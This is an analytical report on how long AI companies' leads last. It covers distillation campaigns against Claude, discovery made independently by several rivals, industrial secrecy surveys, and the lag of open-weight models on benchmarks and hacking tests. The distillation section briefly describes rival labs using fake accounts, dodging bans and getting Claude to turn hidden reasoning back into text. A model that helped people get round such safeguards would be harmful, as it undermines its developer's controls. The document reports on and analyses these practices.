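| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million | 14 days in July | 860,000 |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No count | – | – |
| Zhipu | Not named | 3.4 million | 17 days in June and July | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | Not named | 400,000 | 20 days in March and April | 20,000 |

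These counts don't show how much training data the companies collected. Anthropic says Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude and presented Claude's answers as their own models' work. They saved some of those exchanges for training, but it's unclear how many. Alibaba also used Claude as a research assistant, to help build its training systems and study new model designs. This isn't distillation in the ordinary sense, but it lets a rival use the leader's product to help find its own methods.

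At an assumed 2,000 tokens each and $15 per million tokens, the 151 million exchanges would have cost about $4.5 million. That is less than the cost of training a leading model, which Toner puts at tens or hundreds of millions of dollars.

Anthropic traced the requests through internet addresses, account details and similar evidence that outsiders can't inspect. It also had a reason to publicise them, since it supports limits on chip exports to China and argued that distillation made those limits look less effective than they were. DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax hadn't replied when Fox News' *Top AI firm alleges Chinese labs used 24K fake accounts* and TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation* appeared in February. Tom's Hardware's *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks* (2026) reports that China's government has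 rejected the American claims and threatened "countermeasures" if Washington uses them to hold back Chinese AI. Computer Weekly notes that American developers also face accusations of training on other people's work without permission.

On 23 April, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, issued a memorandum on distillation. An account from Fudan University in Shanghai describes it as a sign of American unease about China's progress, especially in open models. According to ASIS International, a House committee had reported a week earlier that Chinese users still reached American models through resellers and intermediaries abroad, even though the companies had tightened access after DeepSeek's distillation. In June, Anthropic wrote to lawmakers about Alibaba. Lawfare reports that Anthropic had counted 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June.

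### How much the followers gained

The agencies behind the September advisory infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of the Chinese companies' strategy. Toner had concluded from the February evidence that distillation gave Chinese developers at least some benefit but was unlikely to be the main reason they could follow so closely. *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) argues that training on a stronger model's reasoning is a very good way to start teaching a student model to reason, but that losing access to that reasoning wouldn't slow Chinese developers much.

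The Chinese developers must expect a real benefit from running thousands of fake accounts, but the scale of the effort doesn't show how much they gain. Anthropic's head of threat intelligence told Fox News that the gains were "meaningful" but that the company couldn't measure them precisely. In September, Anthropic said its own experiments had produced significant gains from fewer exchanges than the Chinese developers had collected, but it gave no figures.

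Comparing the best models doesn't show how much distillation helps either. *China's Adversarial AI Distillation of US Frontier Models*, by the American think tank SCSP, uses an index that Epoch AI builds from more than 50 tests. On that index, the best Chinese model was about 3 points behind the best American one when R1 came out and about 9 points behind in November 2025. Distillation didn't stop the gap from widening, but the gap might have widened more without it. SCSP warns that such data can't separate the effects of distillation from those of Chinese developers' own work.

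It is also becoming harder to tell which company's model a student model learned from. Lambert writes in *How distillation is used today and what performance uplift it gives* that the best open-weight models are now strong enough to act as teachers, so a developer may not need Claude or GPT. Tom's Hardware cites a report that Thinking Machines, an American company, used Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and other models to produce early training data for its own model. If Moonshot trained Kimi on Claude's answers, Thinking Machines' model could have learned from Claude indirectly, even if the company never queried Claude itself.

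Nearly all of this evidence concerns developers that were some way behind the leader. A company with almost the same technical ability as Anthropic would probably gain less from Claude's answers, since its own model could already write most of them. It might learn more from the launch than from the answers.

### Defences and what they cost

The simplest defence is to hide the reasoning, as OpenAI did with o1. Anthropic now has Claude summarise its reasoning. In *The Distillation Game*, a student model learned less from summaries than from full reasoning, but it still learned something. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) reports that small models can learn complicated tasks, such as planning a trip or serving a customer, from a frontier model whose reasoning is hidden. In most of its tests, these models did better than models that had learned from the full reasoning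 by the standard method. Anthropic also says Moonshot and DeepSeek both found ways to make Claude turn hidden reasoning back into text. Hiding the reasoning also makes it harder for honest customers to see where an answer went wrong.

Companies can also limit who uses the model. Anthropic blocks suspicious requests, bans accounts and sometimes demands proof of identity. When it banned one group of Alibaba's accounts, Alibaba moved its requests to another. Bans can't stop a developer from buying saved conversations from someone else, as SenseTime did.

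Stricter screening would wrongly flag more honest customers, a drawback that Toner stresses. If a company had a million accounts, 1,000 of them belonging to distillers, a test that caught 95% of distillers and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag 950 distillers and 9,990 honest customers. The September advisory recommends subtly changing the answers given to suspected distillers to make those answers less useful as training data. If the company did this to every flagged account, more than ten honest customers would get altered answers for every distiller who did.

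Distillers blocked by one company may simply move to another. Anthropic says Zhipu tried to copy the hacking skills of its Fable model but gave up because of the safeguards. Zhipu then reportedly switched to an older Claude model and to another American company's best model, which it judged easier to use. This may be why American developers have started sharing information about distillation through the Frontier Model Forum.

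A company best protects a model's outputs by not releasing the model. Anthropic says it has seen no attempts to distil Mythos Preview or Mythos 5, which it hasn't opened to the public. But Interconnected's *Why do some Chinese AI labs distill* argues that losing distillation would only set some developers back for a time, and that independent developers would be affected most because others have plenty of data and don't need it.

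A company that keeps a model to itself can still use it for research, but it gives up the sales. Let *w* be the number of months it waits before release, *c* the months a rival then needs to catch up by distillation, and *r* the months the rival would need without ever using the model, counted from the day the leader finished it. The lead lasts for

min(*w* + *c*, *r*) months.

With *c* = 4 and *r* = 9, immediate release gives a lead of four months, and waiting five months extends it to nine. If the model would have earned $500 million a month, the delay costs $2.5 billion in lost sales, which the company might have spent on chips. Waiting longer would lose more sales without extending the lead, because the rival would catch up after nine months even without the product to learn from.

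## How soon rivals find the same thing themselves

A company can keep its staff, guard its files and hold back its products, and still lose its lead because a rival has the same idea. Trade-secret law allows the rival to use a method it discovered independently. A patent would stop the rival, but the company would have to publish the method to get one.

Sometimes that takes only weeks. Reading a language model's weights from memory for every token usually takes longer than the arithmetic. On 30 November 2022 three Google researchers, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias, posted a way round this in *Fast Inference from Transformers via Speculative Decoding*. A small, fast model drafts several tokens, and the large model checks them all in one reading of its weights. If the small model gave a drafted token probability *q* and the large model gives it probability *p*, the large model keeps the token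 with probability min(1, *p*/*q*). At the first rejection it discards the rest of the draft and picks a replacement, using a rule that makes the finished text statistically identical to what it would have written alone. If it keeps each token with probability *α* and the draft is *γ* tokens long, one reading produces on average

(1 − *α*^(*γ*+1)) / (1 − *α*) tokens.

With *α* = 0.8 and *γ* = 4, that is about 3.4 tokens instead of one.

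Nine weeks later, on 2 February 2023, Chen, Borgeaud and colleagues at DeepMind posted the same method in *Accelerating Large Language Model Decoding with Speculative Sampling*. They wrote that their core idea was the same as the Google paper's and that they had worked independently. The two teams had the same parent company, so they weren't commercial rivals. These are publication dates, so the DeepMind team may well have had the method before the Google paper appeared.

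### Why discoveries come in multiples

Sociologists call a discovery that several people make independently a multiple. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, Merton (1963) argues that multiples occur because a discovery becomes nearly inevitable once the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated among scientists and enough of them are paying attention to the problem.

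Speculative decoding is a good example. Both teams could draw on a 2018 Google paper in which a model guessed several tokens ahead and then checked them, and on an old statistical technique for accepting or rejecting samples. Both had large transformers and similar chips. By 2022 every company with a large model wanted it to run faster and more cheaply, so a team could choose to work on this problem without a leak from a rival.

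In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions and discoveries that more than one person had made independently. They concluded that an invention will come once its preconditions are in place, whoever makes it. They noted that at least six men claimed to have applied electricity to the railway, and asked, "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?" (quoted in Kelly, 2010).

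In a 1961 paper, Merton argued that discoveries made only once are the ones that need a special explanation. One of his examples, described in *Classics in Historiography of Science*, comes close to a test of secrecy. The chemist and physicist Henry Cavendish left many of his discoveries unpublished, and other scientists independently rediscovered them after his death.

The law professor Mark Lemley (2012), in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor*, applied the idea to patents. He wrote that two or more teams, working independently, had invented almost every significant new technology at nearly the same time. He thought that inventions with only one inventor often came from an accident or a mistake in an experiment. If so, the secrets that last longest may be those discovered by accident.

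### Problems with the lists

People who list inventions made independently by more than one person have to decide when two inventions are the same. The patent blog post *Do simultanous inventors benefit society equally?* (2016) says Lemley wrongly treats "simultaneous" inventors as if they had all made the same invention. John Howells and Ron Katznelson, in IPWatchdog's *A Critique of Mark Lemley's "The Myth of the Sole Inventor"* (2011), say Lemley got the facts wrong on Edison, the Wright brothers, James Watt and others, but Lemley rejected their critique.

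This objection matters more for patents than for leads. A rival can catch up by using a different method that does the same job. But if the rival's version works much worse, the leader is still ahead, and a list that counts the two methods as one discovery makes the lead look shorter than it was.

A list of multiple discoveries also leaves out everything that only one person found, so we can't use it to work out how common multiples are. Merton's view doesn't give us a way to check either, because someone can always say that a discovery made once would have been made again. *Some Comments on Multiple Discovery in Mathematics* (2014) quotes Merton himself calling the hypothesis "apparently incorrigible".

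To estimate how often people independently make the same discovery, one has to start from a list of discoveries that weren't chosen because several people made them. In *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*, Brian Potter took about 190 inventions made between 1800 and 1970 from a Wikipedia timeline and looked for other people who had tried to make each one. The economist Matt Clancy's *How common is independent discovery?* reviews studies that count ordinary papers and patents. The two approaches give very different results.

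| What the researchers counted | Share with more than one finder |
|---|---|
| Major inventions, including serious attempts that failed | 55% |
| Major inventions, only successes and near-successes | 38% |
| Protein structures, 1999–2017 | 2.9% |
| Scientists' research projects in 1966 | About 2.5% |
| American patents that a later applicant reinvented within ten years | At most about 8% |
| American patent applications in formal disputes over who was first | 0.02% |

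Potter's figures depend on judgements about which discoveries were independent. He tried to exclude copies, such as Thomas Hancock's process for hardening rubber, which Hancock began developing after studying a sample of Charles Goodyear's rubber. But even the stricter of his two rates is about 13 times the rate for proteins.

Most of the difference is probably due to importance, as both Potter and Clancy think. Scientists who study proteins deposit finished structures in a shared database before publication, so the economists Ryan Hill and Carolyn Stein could see when separate teams were working on closely related ones. Proteins that looked more promising in advance attracted many more teams. The most popular group of proteins had almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. A method that would halve a company's training costs is similarly promising, so the rates for major inventions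 are probably a better guide to it than the rates for random papers.

Competition also makes people work faster. According to Kellogg Insight's *Scientists Don't Want to Get Scooped—and It's Hurting Science*, teams in the most competitive protein races deposited their results two months sooner than teams working on less important proteins. Scientists also overestimated their chance of losing a race to another team, guessing 27% when the true figure was about 3%.

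These rates measure how often inventions coincide, but a company with a secret also needs to know how much time separates them. Historians often call two inventions simultaneous when they are a year apart, which would be a long lead in AI. By Potter's dates, for example, Hans von Ohain's jet engine first ran in 1938 and Frank Whittle's in 1939.

### A formula for the wait

Suppose *n* rivals are capable of finding an advance, and each finds it at an average rate of *r* times a year. If they work independently and their rates stay constant, the chance that none has found it after *t* years is

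e^(−*nrt*),

and the mean wait until the first one does is 1/(*nr*) years.

With five rivals and *r* = 0.3 per year, the mean wait until the first rival finds the same thing is 1/1.5 years, or 8 months. If seeing the leader's product triples each rival's rate, the mean wait falls to 2.7 months. The chance that the leader is still alone after six months is 47% at the original rate and 11% at the tripled rate.

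A company can therefore gain time by delaying a product's release, but less than the length of the delay, because a rival may find the method in the meantime. On average, a rival takes 5.5 months to find the method if the company delays release by six months, compared with 2.7 months if it releases the product at once and 8 months if it never releases it.

The formula gives the wait for the first of the five rivals. If the rivals learned nothing from each other, any particular one would need 40 months on average, and the last of the five would need more than seven years. So a company can lose sole possession of a method to independent rediscovery within months, while most of its competitors still lack it. In practice, those competitors won't all have to find the method themselves, because the second company to have it can leak it too.

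The example's rate of 0.3 seems plausible for an advance that every leading company is looking for, but much too high for one that nobody else is thinking about. Clancy does the same kind of calculation for academic papers. If the chance that someone else publishes an idea is 3% a year, the chance that nobody has done so after 20 years is 54%. He guesses that the yearly chance might be 10% for an important paper, which would cut the 54% to 12%. The example's total rate of 1.5 a year is far higher than either of these yearly rates. But if the chance of rediscovery rose in proportion to the number of teams interested, multiplying a 3% rate by 50 for the most popular proteins would also give about 1.5. This comparison is very rough, because the 3% is an average and the 50 is relative to the median.

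### When rivals miss the same thing

Rivals read the same papers, hire from the same universities and often agree about which ideas are a waste of time, so they aren't really independent. If they all dismiss an idea, having more rivals doesn't make rediscovery much faster.

Suppose there is an even chance that the field thinks an idea promising, in which case each of five rivals finds it at a rate of 0.55 a year, and an even chance that the field thinks it hopeless, in which case the rate is 0.05. The average rate is still 0.3. But the mean wait is now

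½ × 1/(5 × 0.55) + ½ × 1/(5 × 0.05) = 2.2 years,

or 26 months instead of 8. The chance that the leader is still alone after two years rises from 5% to 31%. If the leader knows that its rivals consider its approach hopeless, it can expect to be alone for about four years.

Some discoveries have far more independent finders than others. If every discovery had many potential finders, each with the same small, independent chance of making it, the number of actual finders would follow a Poisson distribution, in which very large groups are rare. Li, Lin and Wu (2025), in *Is Science Inevitable?*, compared this prediction with four collections of multiple discoveries, including Merton's 264 cases and a later list of 1,434. In all four, discoveries with many finders were much more common than predicted. Li, Lin and Wu conclude that discoveries aren't independent events, but large differences in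 how attractive problems are to researchers would produce the same pattern. Under either explanation, the average rate of rediscovery is a poor guide to how soon rivals will find a particular company's secret.

One of the four collections, which Li and colleagues built from citations, is less reliable than the others. They grouped papers that had each displaced the same earlier paper as the one later researchers cited. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) points out that the measure they used can miss simultaneous discoveries when one of the papers cites the other.

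Rivals may also lack the means to test an idea. If only two of the five have enough chips to test it, the mean wait in the original example rises from 8 months to 20. Outsiders can easily get *n* wrong because, as Merton notes, the history of a multiple usually records who succeeded and seldom how many others tried and failed.

### Two secrets that held

There are two cases in cryptography where an organisation kept a technical secret and someone else later found it. Until the 1970s, two people who wanted to exchange coded messages had to agree on a secret key beforehand. In January 1970 James Ellis, who worked at GCHQ, the British signals intelligence agency, showed that this wasn't necessary in principle. A recipient could publish one key for locking messages and keep a second key secret for unlocking them. Ellis had no practical way to do it, and his colleagues looked for one until November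 1973. That month Clifford Cocks, a mathematician who had joined GCHQ that autumn, heard about the problem and solved it almost at once.

GCHQ kept all this secret until December 1997. Meanwhile, in November 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University published the general idea, now called public-key cryptography. In April 1977 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology found essentially the same solution as Cocks, which became known as RSA.

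GCHQ took nearly four years to get from the idea of public-key encryption to a working method. Outside researchers took about five months after Diffie and Hellman published the idea, probably because many more people then knew there was a problem worth solving. Very few people outside intelligence agencies studied cryptography in 1970, so few could have rediscovered the idea. GCHQ also sold no product that might have suggested it to them.

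IBM kept its secret much longer, even though it did release the product. In the early 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the American government published for general use in 1977. By 1974 the cipher's designers knew of an attack now called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker encrypts many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, looks for differences that turn up unusually often in the results, and uses them to work out the key. IBM chose the cipher's internal tables to resist this attack and, after discussions with the National Security Agency (NSA), didn't explain why.

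Anyone could study the tables, and many people did, partly because they suspected the NSA had planted a weakness in them. Eli Biham and Shamir published the attack in 1990. They found that DES resisted it surprisingly well and that small changes to the tables made the cipher much weaker, which suggested that the designers had known about the attack. Don Coppersmith, one of the designers, confirmed this in 1994. IBM had itself rediscovered the attack, which the NSA already knew about.

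| Advance | First found | Found again | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public-key cryptography, the idea | January 1970 | November 1976 | 6 years 10 months |
| RSA | November 1973 | April 1977 | 3 years 5 months |
| Differential cryptanalysis | 1974, at IBM | 1990 | About 16 years |
| Speculative decoding | November 2022 | February 2023 | 9 weeks |

Some of the dates in the table are publication dates, so the true gaps may differ somewhat. If each gap were typical of its field, the total rate of rediscovery would have been about 0.06 a year for differential cryptanalysis and 5.7 a year for speculative decoding, almost a hundred times as high. A single case can't establish a rate, but a difference that large makes it unwise to use one value of *r* for every secret.

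The cryptography cases also became famous because the secrets lasted so long. If someone outside GCHQ had published the idea in March 1970, few people would now care that Ellis had it in January. GCHQ had almost no competition outside other governments, whereas a modern AI company competes with thousands of researchers working on nearly the same systems.

### What would change the rate

AI companies now publish less, which should slow rediscovery in the long run because their researchers will have less knowledge in common. Clancy describes research on a similar break during the First World War, when journals from enemy countries arrived more than a year late and citations to the other side's papers fell by 85%. The titles of the two sides' papers became less alike each year of the war. The Cold War kept researchers in some fields apart for decades. In 1990 the Harvard mathematician Persi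 Diaconis said that a Soviet colleague had helped him with a problem that had stumped him for 20 years and that nobody he asked in America could solve.

AI companies are much less isolated from one another than that, because staff move between them and the developers of open-weight models still publish. Secrecy also encourages some duplication, because rivals who don't know that a problem has been solved keep working on it. When the American patent office began publishing applications earlier, the number of later applications that overlapped with pending ones fell by 5–15%.

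Methods that pay off only at large scale could protect a lead better than methods that also work at small scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tries to explain an estimate that better algorithms made training about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. In tests on small models, the main innovations accounted for less than a tenfold gain, and the paper estimates that others would add less than another tenfold. Most of the rest came from replacing the LSTM, an older network design, with the transformer, whose advantage grew with the amount of compute.

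Suppose a new design has no advantage in a small experiment, but its advantage grows as the 0.2 power of compute. At a thousand times the experiment's scale, it reduces the compute needed by a factor of about 4, and at a million times, by a factor of about 16. A rival that tries the design only in the small experiment will conclude that it is useless, so only the few competitors that can afford large tests can find it.

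This protection is limited, partly because developers commonly train models of several sizes and extrapolate. That could reveal that a design improves faster with scale, even if it only matches other designs at small sizes. The companies closest to the leader, which are the most likely to overtake it, can also afford large tests. So scale-dependent methods would mostly widen the gap between the leading group and everyone else.

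AI systems that do research could make rediscovery much faster. If they make every company's research four times as fast, the mean wait in the original example falls from 8 months to 2. The leader would make as much progress in those 2 months as it previously made in 8, so it would be just as far ahead in capability when the first rival finds the method. But if the leader keeps its best system to itself and speeds up fourfold while its rivals only double their speed, the mean wait is 4 months. In that time the leader makes 16 months' worth of progress at the old pace, twice as much as in the original example.

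That assumes research is limited by thinking. If it is limited by the chips needed for experiments, a rival with good AI researchers and few chips will have plenty of ideas it can't test, and its rate of discovery will rise much less. AI systems trained on the same published papers might also suggest the same next step to every company, which would make multiples more common, but they might all overlook the same unfashionable idea. A company that found such an idea by accident could remain the only one to have it for a long time, however fast its rivals worked.

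## How long leads have lasted, in older industries and in AI

Staff moves, product launches and independent rediscovery happen at the same time, and a company that has lost its lead often can't tell which one ended it. Economists studying older industries have asked firms how soon rivals learned about their new technology and how long copying it took. For AI, researchers compare the test scores of released models and count the months between one company reaching a score and another matching it.

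### What manufacturers reported

*How Rapidly Does New Industrial Technology Leak Out?* (1985), by the economist Edwin Mansfield, used data from 100 American firms. On average, rivals knew about a firm's decision to develop a new product or process within about 12 to 18 months. They generally had detailed information about how the product or process worked within about a year. If a product takes three years to develop, a typical rival therefore hears about it by about the halfway point.

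Mansfield's figures come from the firms themselves, which didn't always know what their rivals knew. A firm notices a leak when a competitor brings out something similar, but it may never notice one that only led a competitor to drop a bad project. So information could have leaked sooner than the firms thought.

Rivals also need time and money to copy a product once they know how it works. *Imitation Costs and Patents* (Mansfield, Schwartz and Wagner, 1981) compared what 48 new products in the chemical, drug, electronics and machinery industries had cost their inventors with what it cost, or would have cost, a rival to develop and launch an imitation. On average, the imitation cost about 65% as much as the original and took about 70% as long. In roughly one case in seven it cost at least as much, sometimes because the inventor had know-how that its rivals lacked.

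Suppose a firm spends two years developing a product. Rivals understand it a year after launch, then need 70% as long as the firm did, or about 17 months, to make their own version. The firm's lead lasts about 29 months after launch, but for the last 17 it has no secret left. Rivals who start work before they understand everything will catch up sooner.

Studies that measure when firms use an idea therefore find longer delays than Mansfield's survey did. *How Rapidly Does Science Leak Out?* used citations to follow scientific ideas through the American economy. The most common delay between firms was 3.3 years for science and 4.8 years for technology. A firm has to learn of an idea, use it and write up the result before it can cite the source, so much of that delay comes after the idea has leaked.

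In an earlier paper, Mansfield measured how quickly firms in four industries adopted twelve important innovations. On average, it took nearly eight years for half the firms to adopt one. Secrecy explained little of this delay, since firms could often buy the new equipment. They adopted an innovation faster when it was more profitable and slower when it required a larger investment. An AI company faces a similar delay if it learns a rival's method but must first buy the chips needed to use it.

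Some firms are also better than others at using outside ideas. In *Industrial Innovation in Japan and the United States*, Mansfield found that Japanese firms tended to develop products faster and more cheaply than American ones, but apparently only when the products drew on technology from outside the firm. A company's lead will probably be shorter than average if its followers specialise in adapting other people's work.

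### Secrecy, patents and being first

Two larger surveys asked managers how they protected their innovations. Levin, Klevorick, Nelson and Winter's *Appropriating the Returns from Industrial Research and Development* (1987) surveyed about 650 research managers in 130 lines of business, who rated each method of protection on a seven-point scale. The managers rated being first to market well above patents. They thought secrecy worked better for processes than for products, which anyone can buy and take apart.

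They also rated the ways of learning about a competitor's technology. Doing one's own research came first for both products and processes, and taking the competitor's product apart came second for products. Hiring the competitor's staff and talking to its employees both rated lower. These ratings are opinions about what works, not counts of what happened, and managers have some reason to prefer saying they worked something out themselves to saying they hired someone who knew it. Even so, the ranking is a reason not to blame every short lead on leaks.

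Cohen, Nelson and Walsh (2000), in *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets*, used a 1994 survey of 1,478 American industrial laboratories. Each laboratory estimated the share of its innovations for which a given method had been effective. These are the averages:

| Method of protection | Products | Processes |
|---|---|---|
| Secrecy | 51% | 51% |
| Being first | 53% | 38% |
| Manufacturing strengths | 46% | 43% |
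| Patents | 35% | 23% |

Secrecy had become much more important for products since the earlier survey. An AI company would probably rely on secrecy to protect its training methods, which are processes, and on speed to protect its models, which are products. Secrecy was the best way to protect processes, but it protected only about half of them. Most of the surveyed firms also worked in industries where engineers changed jobs less often than AI researchers do, and where nobody could train a new product on an existing one's answers.

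### How far open-weight models trail

The most regular measurements of lag in AI compare open-weight models with the best closed ones, which users can reach only through the developer. Epoch AI makes this comparison with its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been behind by an average of three months, or about 7 points, since January 2023. In May 2026, Epoch AI put the average since January 2026 at four months, or 8 points.

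For each day, Epoch takes the highest-scoring open-weight model available and finds the last date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. The lag for that day is the time since that date, and Epoch publishes the average over all days.

The result depends heavily on what "significantly better" means. Epoch repeatedly resamples its test results at random, so that some appear more than once and others drop out, and recalculates every model's score each time. It counts an open-weight model as level with a closed one if the open one scores higher in at least 5% of these recalculations.

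Moonshot's open-weight model Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scores 151.0 in the table Epoch AI published in September 2026. The first closed model to beat that score was Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which was released on 18 November 2025 and scores 153.1. By these scores alone, Kimi K2.6 was five months behind. But the two models' error ranges overlap. If Kimi K2.6 scores higher in just 5% of the recalculations, it counts as level with Gemini 3 Pro, and the lag falls to a little over four months because Gemini 3 Pro was the best model until 11 December.

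Uncertainty in the scores therefore makes the lag look shorter. When Epoch required the open-weight model's own score to be higher, the average lag rose from four months to six. The gap in points supports the longer figure. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so 8 points is nearly seven months of progress. Four months is better read as the shortest average lag that fits the data. The change from three months to four may not mean much, since the 90% range for the 8-point gap runs from 7 to 11.

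Some lags were also well above the average. On one independent coding test, *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* found that open-weight models took more than a year to match OpenAI's GPT-4. The lag was similar in Epoch's September scores, where the first open-weight model to pass GPT-4 was Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024, 16 months after GPT-4's release.

### Public tests and private ones

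Developers can tune a model to do well on a test whose questions are public. Epoch warns that open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, which would make its estimate of their lag too short.

*How far behind are open models* tries to measure how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones on 17 tests, eight of which it classes as private. It sets score thresholds on each test, usually five percentage points apart, and measures the time between the first closed model passing a threshold and the first open-weight model passing it. From about 110 of these intervals, it estimates a current lag of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten months on private ones. The lag on both kinds of test was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, and has grown since.

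The public and private tests don't overlap, so their agreement about the trend is reassuring. The difference in level between them is less certain. Few tests cover every important model, so the first model recorded as passing a threshold may not have been the first to do so. An AI model, Claude Opus 4.7, made most of the judgements about this, and people checked some of them. Testers also often run Chinese models on other companies' servers to keep the private questions from leaking, and those servers sometimes run the models slightly badly. Some closed developers had access to part of the "private" material. These last two problems would make the lag look longer than it is.

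Still, these problems are unlikely to explain a lag almost twice as long. According to speculation in the same analysis, the lag is even longer on real work, because the large closed developers have more business customers to learn from and less need to impress anyone with test scores. No good measurement of this exists.

Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with a minimum of four and a maximum of 14. That is longer than the lag Epoch found for open-weight models, partly because Meta, an American company, made the best open-weight models early in that period.

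### The lag on hacking tasks

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* that recent open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months. AISI cares about the lag because it is the time defenders have to prepare before anyone can download a model with today's best hacking skills and remove its safeguards.

In one of two tests, AISI gave two Chinese models, Zhipu's GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek's V4-Pro, 70 short tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program, with five attempts at each. GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models of February 2026, a lag of four months. V4-Pro was five months behind. AISI later repeated the comparison with 96 tasks and allowed 20 times as much text per task, and each model still matched the same closed models.

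The second test was a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Over ten runs, GLM-5.2 got as far on average as Claude Opus 4.5, a closed model released a little under seven months earlier. V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was already seven months old and hadn't been the best closed model for hacking even when it was new. V4-Pro's lag on this test was therefore more than seven months, so the headline range describes GLM-5.2 but not V4-Pro.

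In 2025 AISI had measured lags of six to ten months, so open-weight models seem to have narrowed the gap. AISI trusts the network result less than the short-task results because it has only a few network simulations. A model may also fail in them because it handles long tasks poorly, rather than because it lacks hacking skill. AISI may have slightly underestimated the open-weight models, since it didn't tune its set-up to get the most out of them. They were also cheaper. A full-length network attack cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro.

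AISI's figures and Epoch's average measure slightly different things. AISI compares models by release date, when a follower's lag is smallest. Suppose closed models improve steadily, and every five months a new open-weight model matches the closed models of five months before. The lag is five months on the day of each release and ten months just before the next, so its average over all days is 7.5 months.

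The choice of test matters about as much, and GLM-5.2 has at least four different lags depending on the test. In *How far behind is open-source AI?*, yaroslavvb (2026) found a lag of 3.4 months using an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis. The last row below applies the same rule to Epoch's September scores.

| Test | Closed model used for comparison | GLM-5.2's lag |
|---|---|---|
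| Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4, March 2026 | 3.4 months |
| AISI's short hacking tasks | Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | 4 months |
| AISI's simulated network attack | Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | Just under 7 months |
| Epoch Capabilities Index | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 6.9 months |

Later results suggest a lag at the upper end of AISI's range. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 estimate that GLM-5.3, Zhipu's next model, was six to seven months behind on hacking, and a lag of about seven months on a test of whether models can follow IKEA furniture assembly in photographs.

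A lag of a few months can also mean a large difference in ability. AISI noted that two closed models from April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, had made some of the biggest jumps in hacking ability it had seen. GLM-5.2 matched models from before those jumps. CAISI, the American government's counterpart to AISI, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but significantly less capable than the strongest closed American models.

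The two institutes then tested Moonshot's Kimi K3 together. According to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin on cyber*, it beat GLM-5.2 but remained far behind the American leaders at turning software flaws into working attacks. On Epoch's general index, Kimi K3 was only about four and a half months behind at launch, so a follower can be close behind in general but much further behind in an important skill.

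### Who has been on top

Open-weight developers aren't usually the leader's closest rivals, so their lag is a poor guide to how long the leading company stays ahead of the second. Turnover at the top of Epoch AI's index is a better guide. Epoch found that GPT-4 led for about a year after its release in March 2023, and that the next-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven* cites Epoch's figures that the top model has changed 17 times since Claude 3 Opus displaced GPT-4 in February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks.

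Those figures are for individual models, not companies. When OpenAI replaces o3 with o3-pro, the top model changes but OpenAI keeps the lead. In Epoch's September 2026 scores, OpenAI replaced its own model in eight of the 17 changes, and the other nine moved the lead to another company.

| Leading company | Model that took the lead | Date | Days in the lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4 | 14 March 2023 | 352 |
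| Anthropic | Claude 3 Opus | 29 February 2024 | 40 |
| OpenAI | GPT-4 Turbo | 9 April 2024 | 72 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 20 June 2024 | 84 |
| OpenAI | o1-mini | 12 September 2024 | 200 |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31 March 2025 | 16 |
| OpenAI | o3 | 16 April 2025 | 216 |
| Google | Gemini 3 Pro | 18 November 2025 | 23 |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.2 Pro | 11 December 2025 | 180 |
| Anthropic | Claude Fable 5 | 9 June 2026 | At least 84 |

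The median time a company stayed on top was 78 days, excluding GPT-4's lead and the unfinished one at the end. The lead changed 17 times in the 28 months between February 2024 and June 2026, but OpenAI held it for 80% of that time, including three stretches of about six or seven months. That makes the lead look much more stable than the number of changes alone does.

But a company can hold the lead for six months without being six months ahead, if it keeps releasing better models just before its rivals match the old ones. For the 16 record-setting models from Claude 3 Opus to GPT-5.5 Pro, another company reached the same score after a median of 90 days. The lags ranged from 16 days to about seven months, for o3. GPT-4's earlier lag of almost a year is still the longest.

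A lag of about three months between leading AI companies is far shorter than anything in the industrial surveys, where rivals needed about a year just to find out how a product worked. The comparison slightly overstates how fast AI companies catch up, since a company can match a rival's score without using the same method.

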